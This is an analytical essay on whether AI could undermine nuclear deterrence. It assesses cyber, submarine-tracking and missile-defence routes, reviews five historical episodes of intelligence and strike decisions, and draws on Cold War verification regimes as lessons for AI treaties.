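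Orders to submarines are a weaker point. The United States sends them by very-low-frequency radio, one of the few signals that reach underwater. Its land transmitters are large and easy to hit. The backup is a fleet of aircraft that trail long antennas, but in 1991 the Navy stopped keeping one in the air at all times. pimpale puts the aircraft's transmitting power at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts on land, and thinks an enemy could jam their signals.

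Jamming only delays retaliation. A submarine that an attacker has not found can still fire hours or days later, if its crew has the authority. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may instruct the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. A cyber attack is therefore most useful against missiles that the attacker is about to destroy anyway, and it depends on the rest of the strike succeeding.

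### Stopping the missiles that survive

A defence can try to hit a missile at three stages. In the first few minutes after launch, the engine burns brightly and the warheads are still together, but the interceptor has to be close by. The missile then coasts through space for about 20 minutes, often releasing light decoys that are hard to tell from warheads. In the last half-minute, the air slows the decoys and exposes the real warheads, but each defensive battery can protect only a small area.

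The United States has 44 interceptors to defend the whole country, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. If the United States fires four at each warhead, it can engage eleven warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping them all. A single surviving submarine could launch more than 100 warheads.

The defence needs 12 interceptors per warhead, or 1,200 in total, for a 99% chance of stopping 100 warheads. At about $70 million each, they would cost $84 billion. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price to about $3 million each, for a total of $3.6 billion, although silos would add billions more. But if each warhead came with ten decoys that the defence could not tell from the real thing, it would need about 13,000 interceptors, costing $40 billion even at the lower price. A shared fault in the interceptors' software would make the defence less reliable than calculated, because the calculation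 assumes that each interceptor hits or misses independently.

A laser might solve the problem of telling decoys from warheads. A laser pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. The American "Star Wars" programme of the 1980s explored methods like this but never put one into service.

Pimpale's other proposal is to keep interceptors in orbit and hit missiles just after launch, before they release any decoys. At any moment, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. He assumes it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten launched from the same place. He puts the cost at $20 billion, half to build the interceptors and half to launch them.

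That figure depends heavily on two guesses. He assumes that launches will cost $100 a kilogram, although they now cost about $1,600. He also assumes that an interceptor will cost $100,000, although a 1988 estimate was around $1 million in today's money. At the higher prices, the total would be about $260 billion. A submarine with 20 missiles would double it, and interceptors in low orbit need replacing every few years. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a defence costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

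A rival whose missiles could no longer get through the other side's defenses would look for other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a state could hide small nuclear bombs in the attacker's country, and asks why smugglers who bring in huge amounts of drugs could not bring in bombs. He doesn't think AI could reliably find them all. Both options would make a first strike harder, but a world with nuclear bombs hidden in cities would be far more dangerous in other ways.

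### Why Pimpale and his critics disagree

Pimpale and his critics agree on most of the physics but disagree about how quickly AI will speed up research, how long it takes to turn a design into working equipment, and whether the defender can keep up.

AI has progressed faster at research than pimpale assumed. He expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but METR reported in November 2026 that public models could already do, about half the time, some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Much of the engineering may therefore become cheap well before the mid-2030s.

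Making engineering cheaper lowers the cost of hardware by a smaller proportion. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% was the direct cost of what they sold, including materials, welding and assembly. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall by about half to two-thirds, but his argument depends on a fall of nine-tenths. He expects the rest to come from cheaper parts, whose prices also include a lot of engineering, and from automating desk work on the production side. Such savings are plausible for items made in small numbers, such as the sensors that satellites use to determine their orientation, but less so for rocket fuel or concrete.

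Fearon thinks the longest delays will come outside the laboratory, in building factories, training crews and settling thousands of arguments about how to use a new weapon. He also sees no way for AI to estimate reliably whether an untested strike would work.

The defender's position depends on how far behind it is in AI. Like Finke, Pimpale puts the American lead at about seven months, and he estimates that building the systems would take two to five years. If the lead stayed the same, Chinese engineers would have AI as good as that used to design an American satellite network long before the network was finished. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing, which he says might happen because better AI helps to build still better AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, don't need advanced AI.

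The critics have the better argument about the visible parts of a strike, because satellites and interceptors take years to build and many of the defender's answers take only months. Their argument is weaker for the hidden gains in intelligence analysis that Winter-Levy himself warns about, because a country won't hurry to put up netting against a threat it doesn't know about.

### Which route would matter first

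| Route | When AI could make a difference | What the rival might see |
|---|---|---|
| Command networks | Now, mostly by causing delay | An intruder, or nothing |
| Mobile launchers | Now for image analysis; from 2028 for new radar satellites | Satellite launches, but not better analysis |
| Submarines | Soon for sonar analysis; two to four years for a full search system | Drones and satellites, but not better analysis |
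| Missile defence | Three to five years | Interceptor fields and thousands of launches |

The times for submarines and missile defence are pimpale's, and they start when a country with a large AI lead decides to build.

Cyber attack comes first because it needs no new factories or satellites, but it would add little to the chance of a successful strike. An attacker might have a 0.54 chance of destroying all twelve submarines, a 0.90 chance of destroying every mobile launcher and a 0.95 chance of hitting the silos before their missiles leave. If these are independent, q, the chance that the whole strike succeeds, is 0.46. A cyber attack that made it certain the silos would be hit in time would raise q to 0.49, while perfect tracking of launchers would raise it to 0.51. Perfect submarine detection would raise it to 0.86, so a hidden advance in sonar would matter more than a visible fleet of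 radar satellites. None of these three improvements alone would reach the 0.990 needed in the baseline case.

A cyber attack could change the other side's calculation much more. Suppose Chinese officials put r, the chance that the United States will attack or overpower them, at 0.30, and then find an American program inside their launch network. If r rises to 0.55, their strike threshold falls from 0.69 to 0.45. Their own q of 0.46 would then exceed the threshold, so they would strike first, even though the program had raised the American chance of success by only three percentage points.

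## Did nuclear rivals grow safer when they knew more about each other?

If Chinese officials found an American program in their launch network, they would know more about American AI and be more likely to strike. Supporters of verified limits expect that knowing more usually makes a rival less likely to strike. AI rivalries are too new to settle the question. But governments have badly misjudged each other's weapons and plans before, and in several cases their own papers record what they did when they got better information.

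### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted for years about how many such missiles he had. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned of a coming "gap" in which American missiles would lag far behind Soviet ones, and said the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union. But the United States was unwilling to strike first, so its weapons would have to survive a Soviet attack.

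American agencies had so little evidence that their forecasts of Soviet missile numbers differed widely. According to a CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA had predicted in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy had predicted 50, and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, the CIA had predicted 400 and the Air Force 700.

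Then American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and they had not previously suspected two of the five confirmed or possible missile complexes they listed. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and held to about 50 launchers. Historians now put the real number at about half a dozen or fewer.

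The new count made Americans less afraid of a Soviet attack. It also made a first strike of their own look more practical. Khrushchev was threatening to end Western access to West Berlin, and the only American plan for a nuclear war, known as SIOP-62, would have killed about 54% of the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, wanted a smaller option. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, worked it out like this:

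1. To paralyse the nuclear threat to the United States, bombers would have to hit 88 points: 46 bomber bases, 26 airfields the bombers would use on the way, and 16 points at eight suspected missile sites.
2. The 26 airfields could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave.
3. A third of the 62, or 21, were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough.
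4. If a quarter of the aircraft turned back or crashed, 55 would have to set out.

The 41 bombers would fly in low and separately, and all would begin bombing within 15 minutes of each other. Kaysen thought the first wave might kill half a million to a million Soviet citizens. The plan depended on having few targets, because a large raid would probably give the Soviet Union time to launch. If the CIA's forecast of 150 missiles had been right, nobody could have drawn up a plan like this.

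Kaysen thought it had only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". There might be more missile sites, the Soviet bombers might be dispersed or already in the air, and submarines might be at sea. He calculated that even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people.

That is far from the 99% confidence the baseline strike calculation requires. But Kaysen imagined that fighting over Berlin had already gone badly and that the president was about to choose between the raid and SIOP-62, so he was not comparing the raid with peace. If the value of waiting, W, is −900 because an all-out war is about to start anyway, the strike threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.10.

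Other officials were asking similar questions. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, Taylor passed on a list of questions for Thomas Power, the general in charge of the American bomber force. One concerned the charge that SIOP-62 was too rigid to allow a limited surprise first strike. In *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), the historian William Burr describes Power's advice to President Kennedy that, if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Power also doubted the new missile count and wanted to send spy planes back over the Soviet Union to gather more information.

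A draft memorandum to the president, *Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), estimated what might happen if the United States attacked. Soviet retaliation might kill up to 9 million Americans and 35 million Western Europeans if Soviet forces were not on alert, or up to 47 million and 64 million if they were. The draft warned that the Soviet Union might have undiscovered missiles, and that one breach of radio silence might reveal the attack.

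The American Prospect (1994) reported that in July 1961 military leaders presented Kennedy with an assessment of plans for a preemptive strike, based on a growing American lead in missiles. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) disputes this, because the briefing analysed a Soviet surprise attack and the American response, and the people who prepared it did not write war plans. Kaysen's study is better evidence that officials considered a first strike, though it only proposed further planning.

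Kennedy did not strike, and by Burr's account he was more interested in avoiding nuclear war. Some invented numbers show how the new count could still have brought him closer to striking. Suppose that before the satellites, American planners put r, the chance of being attacked or overpowered, at 0.3 and q, their own chance of success, at 0.1. Afterwards they put r at 0.05 and q at 0.5. Their threshold, the chance of success they need before striking, rises from 0.69 to 0.94. But q rises more, so the gap between the two shrinks from 0.59 to 0.44.

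In October 1961 the administration decided to tell Khrushchev it knew that the missile gap was in America's favour. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, later told WGBH that he and his colleagues had realised this by February or March. In a speech on 21 October, quoted at length in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow over Berlin.

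Khrushchev had dropped his Berlin deadline four days before the speech, so the speech can't have caused that. Soviet leaders learned from it that their bluff had failed and that the Americans probably knew where many of their missiles were. The following year they secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much they were trying to make up for their weakness and how much to protect Cuba, but the weakness was surely part of it. If so, information that calmed Washington helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

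The American opportunity did not last. In September 1963 Kennedy heard a new official study, which found that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear war, even if the United States launched first. According to the National Security Archive, he concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. The Soviet force had become larger and safer from attack, even though the Americans were counting it better every year.

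### China's nuclear programme, 1963 to 1964

Kennedy's advisers were also thinking about attacking China, which had no nuclear weapons yet. Burr and Richelson (2001) report in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that Air Force officers had warned early in 1961 that China might test a bomb by the end of that year. The CIA at first expected a test in 1963, but in late 1962 it drafted an estimate that put the test some years later.

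American officials and analysts disagreed even more about what China would do with a bomb. The most alarming forecast in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014) comes from a Pentagon office, which wrote that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Analysts at RAND and the State Department expected China to be cautious because it would remain much weaker than the United States. One State Department official, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, even thought a small Chinese arsenal might help the United States by worrying the Soviets.

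Kennedy took the threat seriously enough for the Pentagon to begin planning. In June 1963 the head of the American arms control agency, William Foster, suggested that with Soviet help the United States could deal with China, even if that took "an accidental drop on their facilities". In December the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an attack with conventional bombs was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons as well.

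Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the case for waiting. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964), he wrote that the United States could destroy the sites it knew about, a reactor at Baotou and an unfinished uranium plant at Lanzhou, but could not be sure there were no others. Even photographs covering all of China might miss something as small as a plutonium reactor, and no photograph could identify a research laboratory. An attack would delay the programme by four or five years at best, after which the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions.

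Johnson accepted that striking early would be easier, because once China had a stockpile, an attacker would also have to destroy its airfields and missiles. He still thought the danger too small to justify the political damage from a strike, because China would not invite its own destruction by using nuclear weapons first.

The strike calculation shows how much depended on that forecast. Suppose a successful attack would be worth 10 and a failed one −20. If waiting does no harm, planners need a 67% chance of success to justify attacking. If they believe the Pentagon office and expect waiting to leave them 10 worse off, they need only a 33% chance, even though the photographs are the same.

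On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked, unilateral US attack to stop China from getting nuclear weapons, but they remained interested in acting with the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that the Soviets were not interested. At lunch on 15 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said he had no policy reason to want precise intelligence about when China would test a nuclear weapon. McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted Rusk's explanation that the test was inevitable and that he could think of nothing he would do differently if he knew the date.

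China tested its bomb a month later. Three weeks before Rusk's lunch, the CIA had predicted that the test would probably not happen until after the end of the year. American analysts had also expected the bomb to contain plutonium from a reactor like the one at Baotou. Instead, it contained enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they thought had not been running long enough to supply it. An American attack concentrated on the reactor would have left the Lanzhou plant standing.

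In December, Rathjens (1964), an official at the arms control agency, reopened the question in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. He argued that Johnson had given too much weight to China's industrial weakness. A weak country with a modest arsenal could eventually do unacceptable damage to a strong one, he wrote, and Americans would probably care more about losing two or three cities than Chinese leaders would. He thought an attack, or at least talks with Moscow about one, might be worth reconsidering.

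Rathjens correctly predicted that China would one day be able to destroy American cities, and Johnson that it would be careful with its weapons. Within eight years an American president was visiting Beijing. Doubt about the targets helped prevent an American attack, but so did the belief that the United States could live with a nuclear China. Had the Americans expected China to be more dangerous, they might have attacked even with the same incomplete list of targets.

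### The Soviet war scare, 1981 to 1983

By the 1980s both superpowers could count each other's missiles fairly well, but Soviet leaders were unsure what the Americans meant to do with theirs. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to look for signs of one. In an operation called RYaN, they watched how many windows were lit at night in government buildings and whether blood banks were collecting more blood.

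Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. The KGB was gathering far more information than before but was no better informed, because his colleagues sent in the worrying reports Moscow had asked for, and Moscow took them as confirmation.

A 1990 report by an American presidential advisory board describes a Soviet computer model that combined about 40,000 pieces of data into a single score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. Soviet officials considered 60 the lowest safe score. By 1984 the score was about 45.

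In the autumn of 1983 the United States was about to place new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In November, NATO staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert in response. He didn't know how frightened the Soviet side might be, and the advisory board thought his decision was lucky.

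Analysts and historians disagree about how close the episode came to war. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack and that much of the alarm was propaganda. The advisory board criticised that conclusion in 1990, writing that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, in a 2020 article on "the war scare that wasn't", found that the Soviet response was limited and that Soviet officers recognised that it was an exercise.

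Nobody has produced evidence that Soviet leaders considered launching their missiles during Able Archer, so on the public record the sceptics are probably right about that week. The wider Soviet fear of attack is harder to dismiss as propaganda, because Andropov had set up RYaN two years earlier and ran it in secret.

Two spies seem to have eased tensions. Rainer Rupp, who worked at NATO headquarters and passed its documents to East Germany, has said he reported that NATO was not preparing to attack. The British passed Washington Gordievsky's reports that some Soviet leaders were truly afraid. President Ronald Reagan later wrote that this surprised him, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. The secrets that helped were about plans and fears, and neither spy had told his side where to find the other's missiles.

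### Iraq, to 2003

Saddam Hussein had little to hide by the late 1990s. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, mostly in 1991, and had ended its nuclear programme. American leaders wanted proof of this, but Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, might have seen the same proof as a chance to attack.

In 2004, after his capture, Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons, also concluded that Hussein left it unclear whether Iraq had them partly to deter Iran. Hussein kept the secret so well that some of his own generals were shocked to learn, a few months before the war, that Iraq had none.

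The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has questioned how deliberate this was. In her account, Iraqi officials had lied to inspectors early on and then feared that each honest correction would bring punishment for the earlier lie. Hussein also had trouble getting his officials to cooperate. Both explanations can be true, and under either one Iraq seemed to be hiding weapons when it was mostly disarmed.

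Better information about Iraq's weapons arrived in time to inform the decision to invade. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

American officials interpreted even Iraqi cooperation as deceit. At the UN in February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell quoted an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions and presented it as a cover-up. American researchers who later studied captured Iraqi records thought the Iraqi officers had probably been trying to comply by getting rid of leftovers that might look suspicious.

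The weapons were the main public justification for the war, but some American officials had wanted to remove Hussein for years, so the war might have happened even with better intelligence. Nor can anyone show that the ambiguity deterred Iran, which had other reasons not to attack. The clearest lesson is that the bluff left Iraq exposed to the United States, which would have had a much weaker case for invading if it had believed the truth.

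### Iran, 2025 to 2026

Iran had a large nuclear programme that inspectors could partly see. In February 2021 it stopped giving them the extra access it had promised under the 2015 nuclear deal, and in 2022 it removed many of their cameras. The IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had built. But its inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, and they estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

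Israel attacked that day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the Israeli attack, but the lost monitoring does not easily explain the timing, because Iran had cut back inspectors' access more than four years earlier. More recently, the stockpile had grown, and inspectors had measured the growth. An attack had also become easier, because Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in 2024 and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah.

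Iran's intentions were also in dispute, and better measurements of its uranium could not have settled the question. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but President Trump later said they were wrong.

After the attacks Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left. Some later returned to undamaged sites, but by November 2025 none had returned to the bombed enrichment plants, and the agency could not verify where the highly enriched uranium was. Before June it had known the amount almost to the kilogram. When the United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026, the missing uranium was one of their concerns, but they also attacked Iran's missiles and its leaders. The first attack fairly clearly caused most of the loss of monitoring, but we can't tell how much that loss contributed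 to the second attack.

### Comparing the five episodes

| Episode | Main unknown | Who was exposed | Effect on the pressure to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Present forces | The weaker side, by satellites | American fear fell, but a first strike looked more feasible |
| China | Future forces | The weaker side, in part | Doubt about targets and a mild forecast favoured waiting |
| War scare | Intentions | The stronger side's plans and the weaker side's fear | Probably fell |
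| Iraq | Present weapons | The weaker side, too late to matter | None visible |
| Iran | Future forces and intentions | The weaker side, in detail until June 2025 | Attacked both with and without good monitoring |

Exposure was most dangerous for the weaker side. Kaysen got his target list from the same satellites that found the few Soviet missiles, while Gilpatric could describe American strength in public without making the United States any easier to attack. Iraq was an exception, because it was weak but would probably have been safer if the Americans had believed it was disarmed. The United States already knew it could defeat Iraq, and showing weakness is less risky when the stronger side is sure it would win and is looking for a reason to attack.

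Information about a rival's intentions did more good than information about its forces, at least in 1983. But this conclusion rests on one episode, and historians doubt that the episode was very dangerous to begin with.

The ability to retaliate explains the outcomes about as well as knowledge does. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union or the United States, which could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq and Iran, the two countries that were attacked, had none. China is an exception, because it had none in 1964 and wasn't attacked, but knowledge may still have mattered much less than the ability to retaliate. Including Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor would add one more attack on a country without nuclear weapons.

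Five cases are also a small sample, and they are famous because something went wrong or nearly did. If rivals learned something reassuring and then relaxed, they would have left historians little to write about. Most of the surviving papers are American, so we know much more about Kaysen's reasoning than about that of his Soviet counterparts. No country has launched a nuclear first strike on a nuclear rival, so we can't learn from these five cases what would cause one.

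### How far they carry over to AI

The missile gap is a good guide to what happens if one side learns that the other's hiding places don't work. A Chinese navy whose decoys turned out to be useless would be in much the same position as Khrushchev in October 1961. But the missile gap is a poor guide to counting AI. A photograph could show that a missile complex existed, and analysts could predict that the total would change little for months because the Soviet Union was waiting for a new type of missile. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its models can do now or what they will do after the next training run.

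The missile gap also shows how uncertainty can affect rivals short of war. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, expects doubt about the nuclear balance to encourage arms races and aggressive spying, though it may also reduce the incentive to strike first. The prediction about arms races fits 1961 well. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles after a scare about Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist.

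The deliberation over China is the closest precedent for a decision about a feared future AI. Officials had to guess about a programme they couldn't fully see and about how China would behave in fifteen years. But they expected Chinese power to grow slowly, and they knew a test would reveal the first bomb. The Modern War Institute notes that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. A government that expects no such signal, and thinks it has months instead of years, would find it harder to follow Johnson's advice. However, both the United States and China can now retaliate, which makes attacking far more dangerous than it was in 1964.

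The war scare may apply most directly to military AI, because it mainly involved people misreading each other and a machine adding up ambiguous signs. The KGB watched office windows for RYaN, but a modern version could watch millions of signals. If its designers assumed that an attack was coming, it would find more evidence of one than Gordievsky's colleagues did, and its reports would probably be more convincing.

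A country would find it harder to prove that it lacked a military AI model than Iraq did to prove that it lacked banned weapons. Hussein could at least have shown inspectors empty bunkers. A country with no model for tracking submarines would have nothing to show, and a rival could always suspect that the model was on a computer somewhere else. A government behind in AI would also have Hussein's reason for keeping quiet about it.

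An attack on a rival's data centres might leave the attacker knowing less about what the rival has, as happened with Iran's nuclear sites. The attackers destroyed buildings whose contents inspectors had measured, and afterwards nobody outside Iran could say where the most important material was. AI models could be even harder to track, because uranium exists in a fixed amount, while the owner of a bombed data centre might have copied its best model to a dozen other sites the week before.

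## What past inspection regimes revealed and what they missed

International inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had because Iran let them into its enrichment plants. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about that kind of access. Each wanted to catch the other cheating, and each worried about what else the other's inspectors would see. They tried a treaty with no inspections at all, limits that satellites could check, and treaties that sent inspectors to each other's missile bases.

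### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban on nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive (2003), they concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But some earthquakes looked like explosions on a seismometer, so the United States insisted on sending inspectors to the site of suspicious events.

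In the early 1960s American officials usually wanted 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and hinted at two or three again a year later. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had come down to between eight and ten. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already mentioned two to four, but the negotiator denied it. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven. In April the American and British ambassadors took a compromise to Moscow, which was for 30 visits over seven years according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

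A quota of 20 implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors always recognised a test site when they visited one. Twenty visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 90% chance of catching at least one test. Seven visits would have a 53% chance, and three a 27% chance. If the cheating went on for seven years, even three visits a year would have an 89% chance, but by then the Soviet Union would have carried out 70 tests.

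The gap between three and seven therefore mattered, but no number was obviously right. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Some of that uncertainty came from new American data that turned out to be wrong. The data had suggested that the Geneva scientists badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

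Khrushchev had reason to refuse inspections of suspicious tremors because, as he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of inspections had some basis, since President Eisenhower had seen them partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, but he admitted that a tremor might come from near a sensitive defence installation, and he had no specific answer to that.

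The August 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union then tested routinely. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that when radioactive material leaked from these tests, the two governments kept to a "gentlemen's agreement" not to argue publicly about possible breaches.

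Monitoring later improved greatly. A worldwide network designed for 300 sensor stations has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But the 1996 treaty it was meant to serve, which would ban every nuclear explosion, has never entered into force, so verification was not the only obstacle.

### Limits that a satellite could check

The Soviet Union still refused inspections when it negotiated the first limits on long-range missiles with the United States. The 1972 agreements therefore limited things that satellites could count. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, and neither could start building more. Each could add some launchers on submarines if it scrapped older ones.

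Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, but neither had to change its existing construction practices. The United States also wanted to ban truck-mounted launchers because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused, and the agreement did not cover them.

Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. In 1968, the United States had begun testing missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites an official's estimate that the 1,710 American missiles allowed in 1972 accounted for about 5,900 warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying similar missiles in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year.

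Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads for each of 1,000 silos, it needs 2,000 single-warhead missiles, and it uses up its own force faster than it destroys the enemy's. With ten warheads on each missile, it needs only 200 missiles. *SALT II*, a history by the Pentagon's own OSD Historical Office, acknowledges that the agreements made the arms race worse by not limiting warheads or modernisation.

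Multiple warheads went unrestricted mainly because President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead in them, and less because of the limits of satellites. Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would catch up. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, argued for a ban in 1969 and warned that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

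The clearest violation of the period was of a companion treaty that limited missile defences. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and a photograph was enough to check this. A radar there could warn of an attack but would be badly placed to guide interceptors across the country.

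In July 1983 an American satellite found a radar ten storeys high near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. It had already been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that it broke the treaty because it faced inwards. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation publicly in October 1989, six years after the satellite found the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

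### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature six weeks before the missile agreements. It banned a whole class of weapons but didn't require governments to declare anything or give them a right to inspect each other. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted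 that the military was responsible.

Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that did not fit their hosts' explanations. A later arrangement for mutual visits broke down before foreigners reached the main Russian military laboratories.

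Inspectors might have struggled even with a right to visit. As Daley notes, citing Vaynman and Volpe, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand next to valuable commercial secrets. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s but failed, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Still, the visitors of 1991 became suspicious within days, and a programme of that size would have been much harder to hide from inspectors who could visit at short notice and take samples.

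### At the factory gate

The Soviet Union accepted serious inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other how many it had and where they were, and inspectors watched as the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. A total ban is easier to check than a limit of 500 missiles, for example, because finding a single missile proves a violation and inspectors don't need a complete count.

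New missiles were harder to check. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. The treaty let up to 30 American monitors live beside the factory and watch its gates. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a monitored exit. The monitors measured it and, if the measurements were inconclusive, X-rayed it. They never went inside the factory. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah.

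The inspectors visited only sites that the other side had declared, so satellites and spies had to find any others. The treaty also did not require either side to destroy the warheads it took off the missiles.

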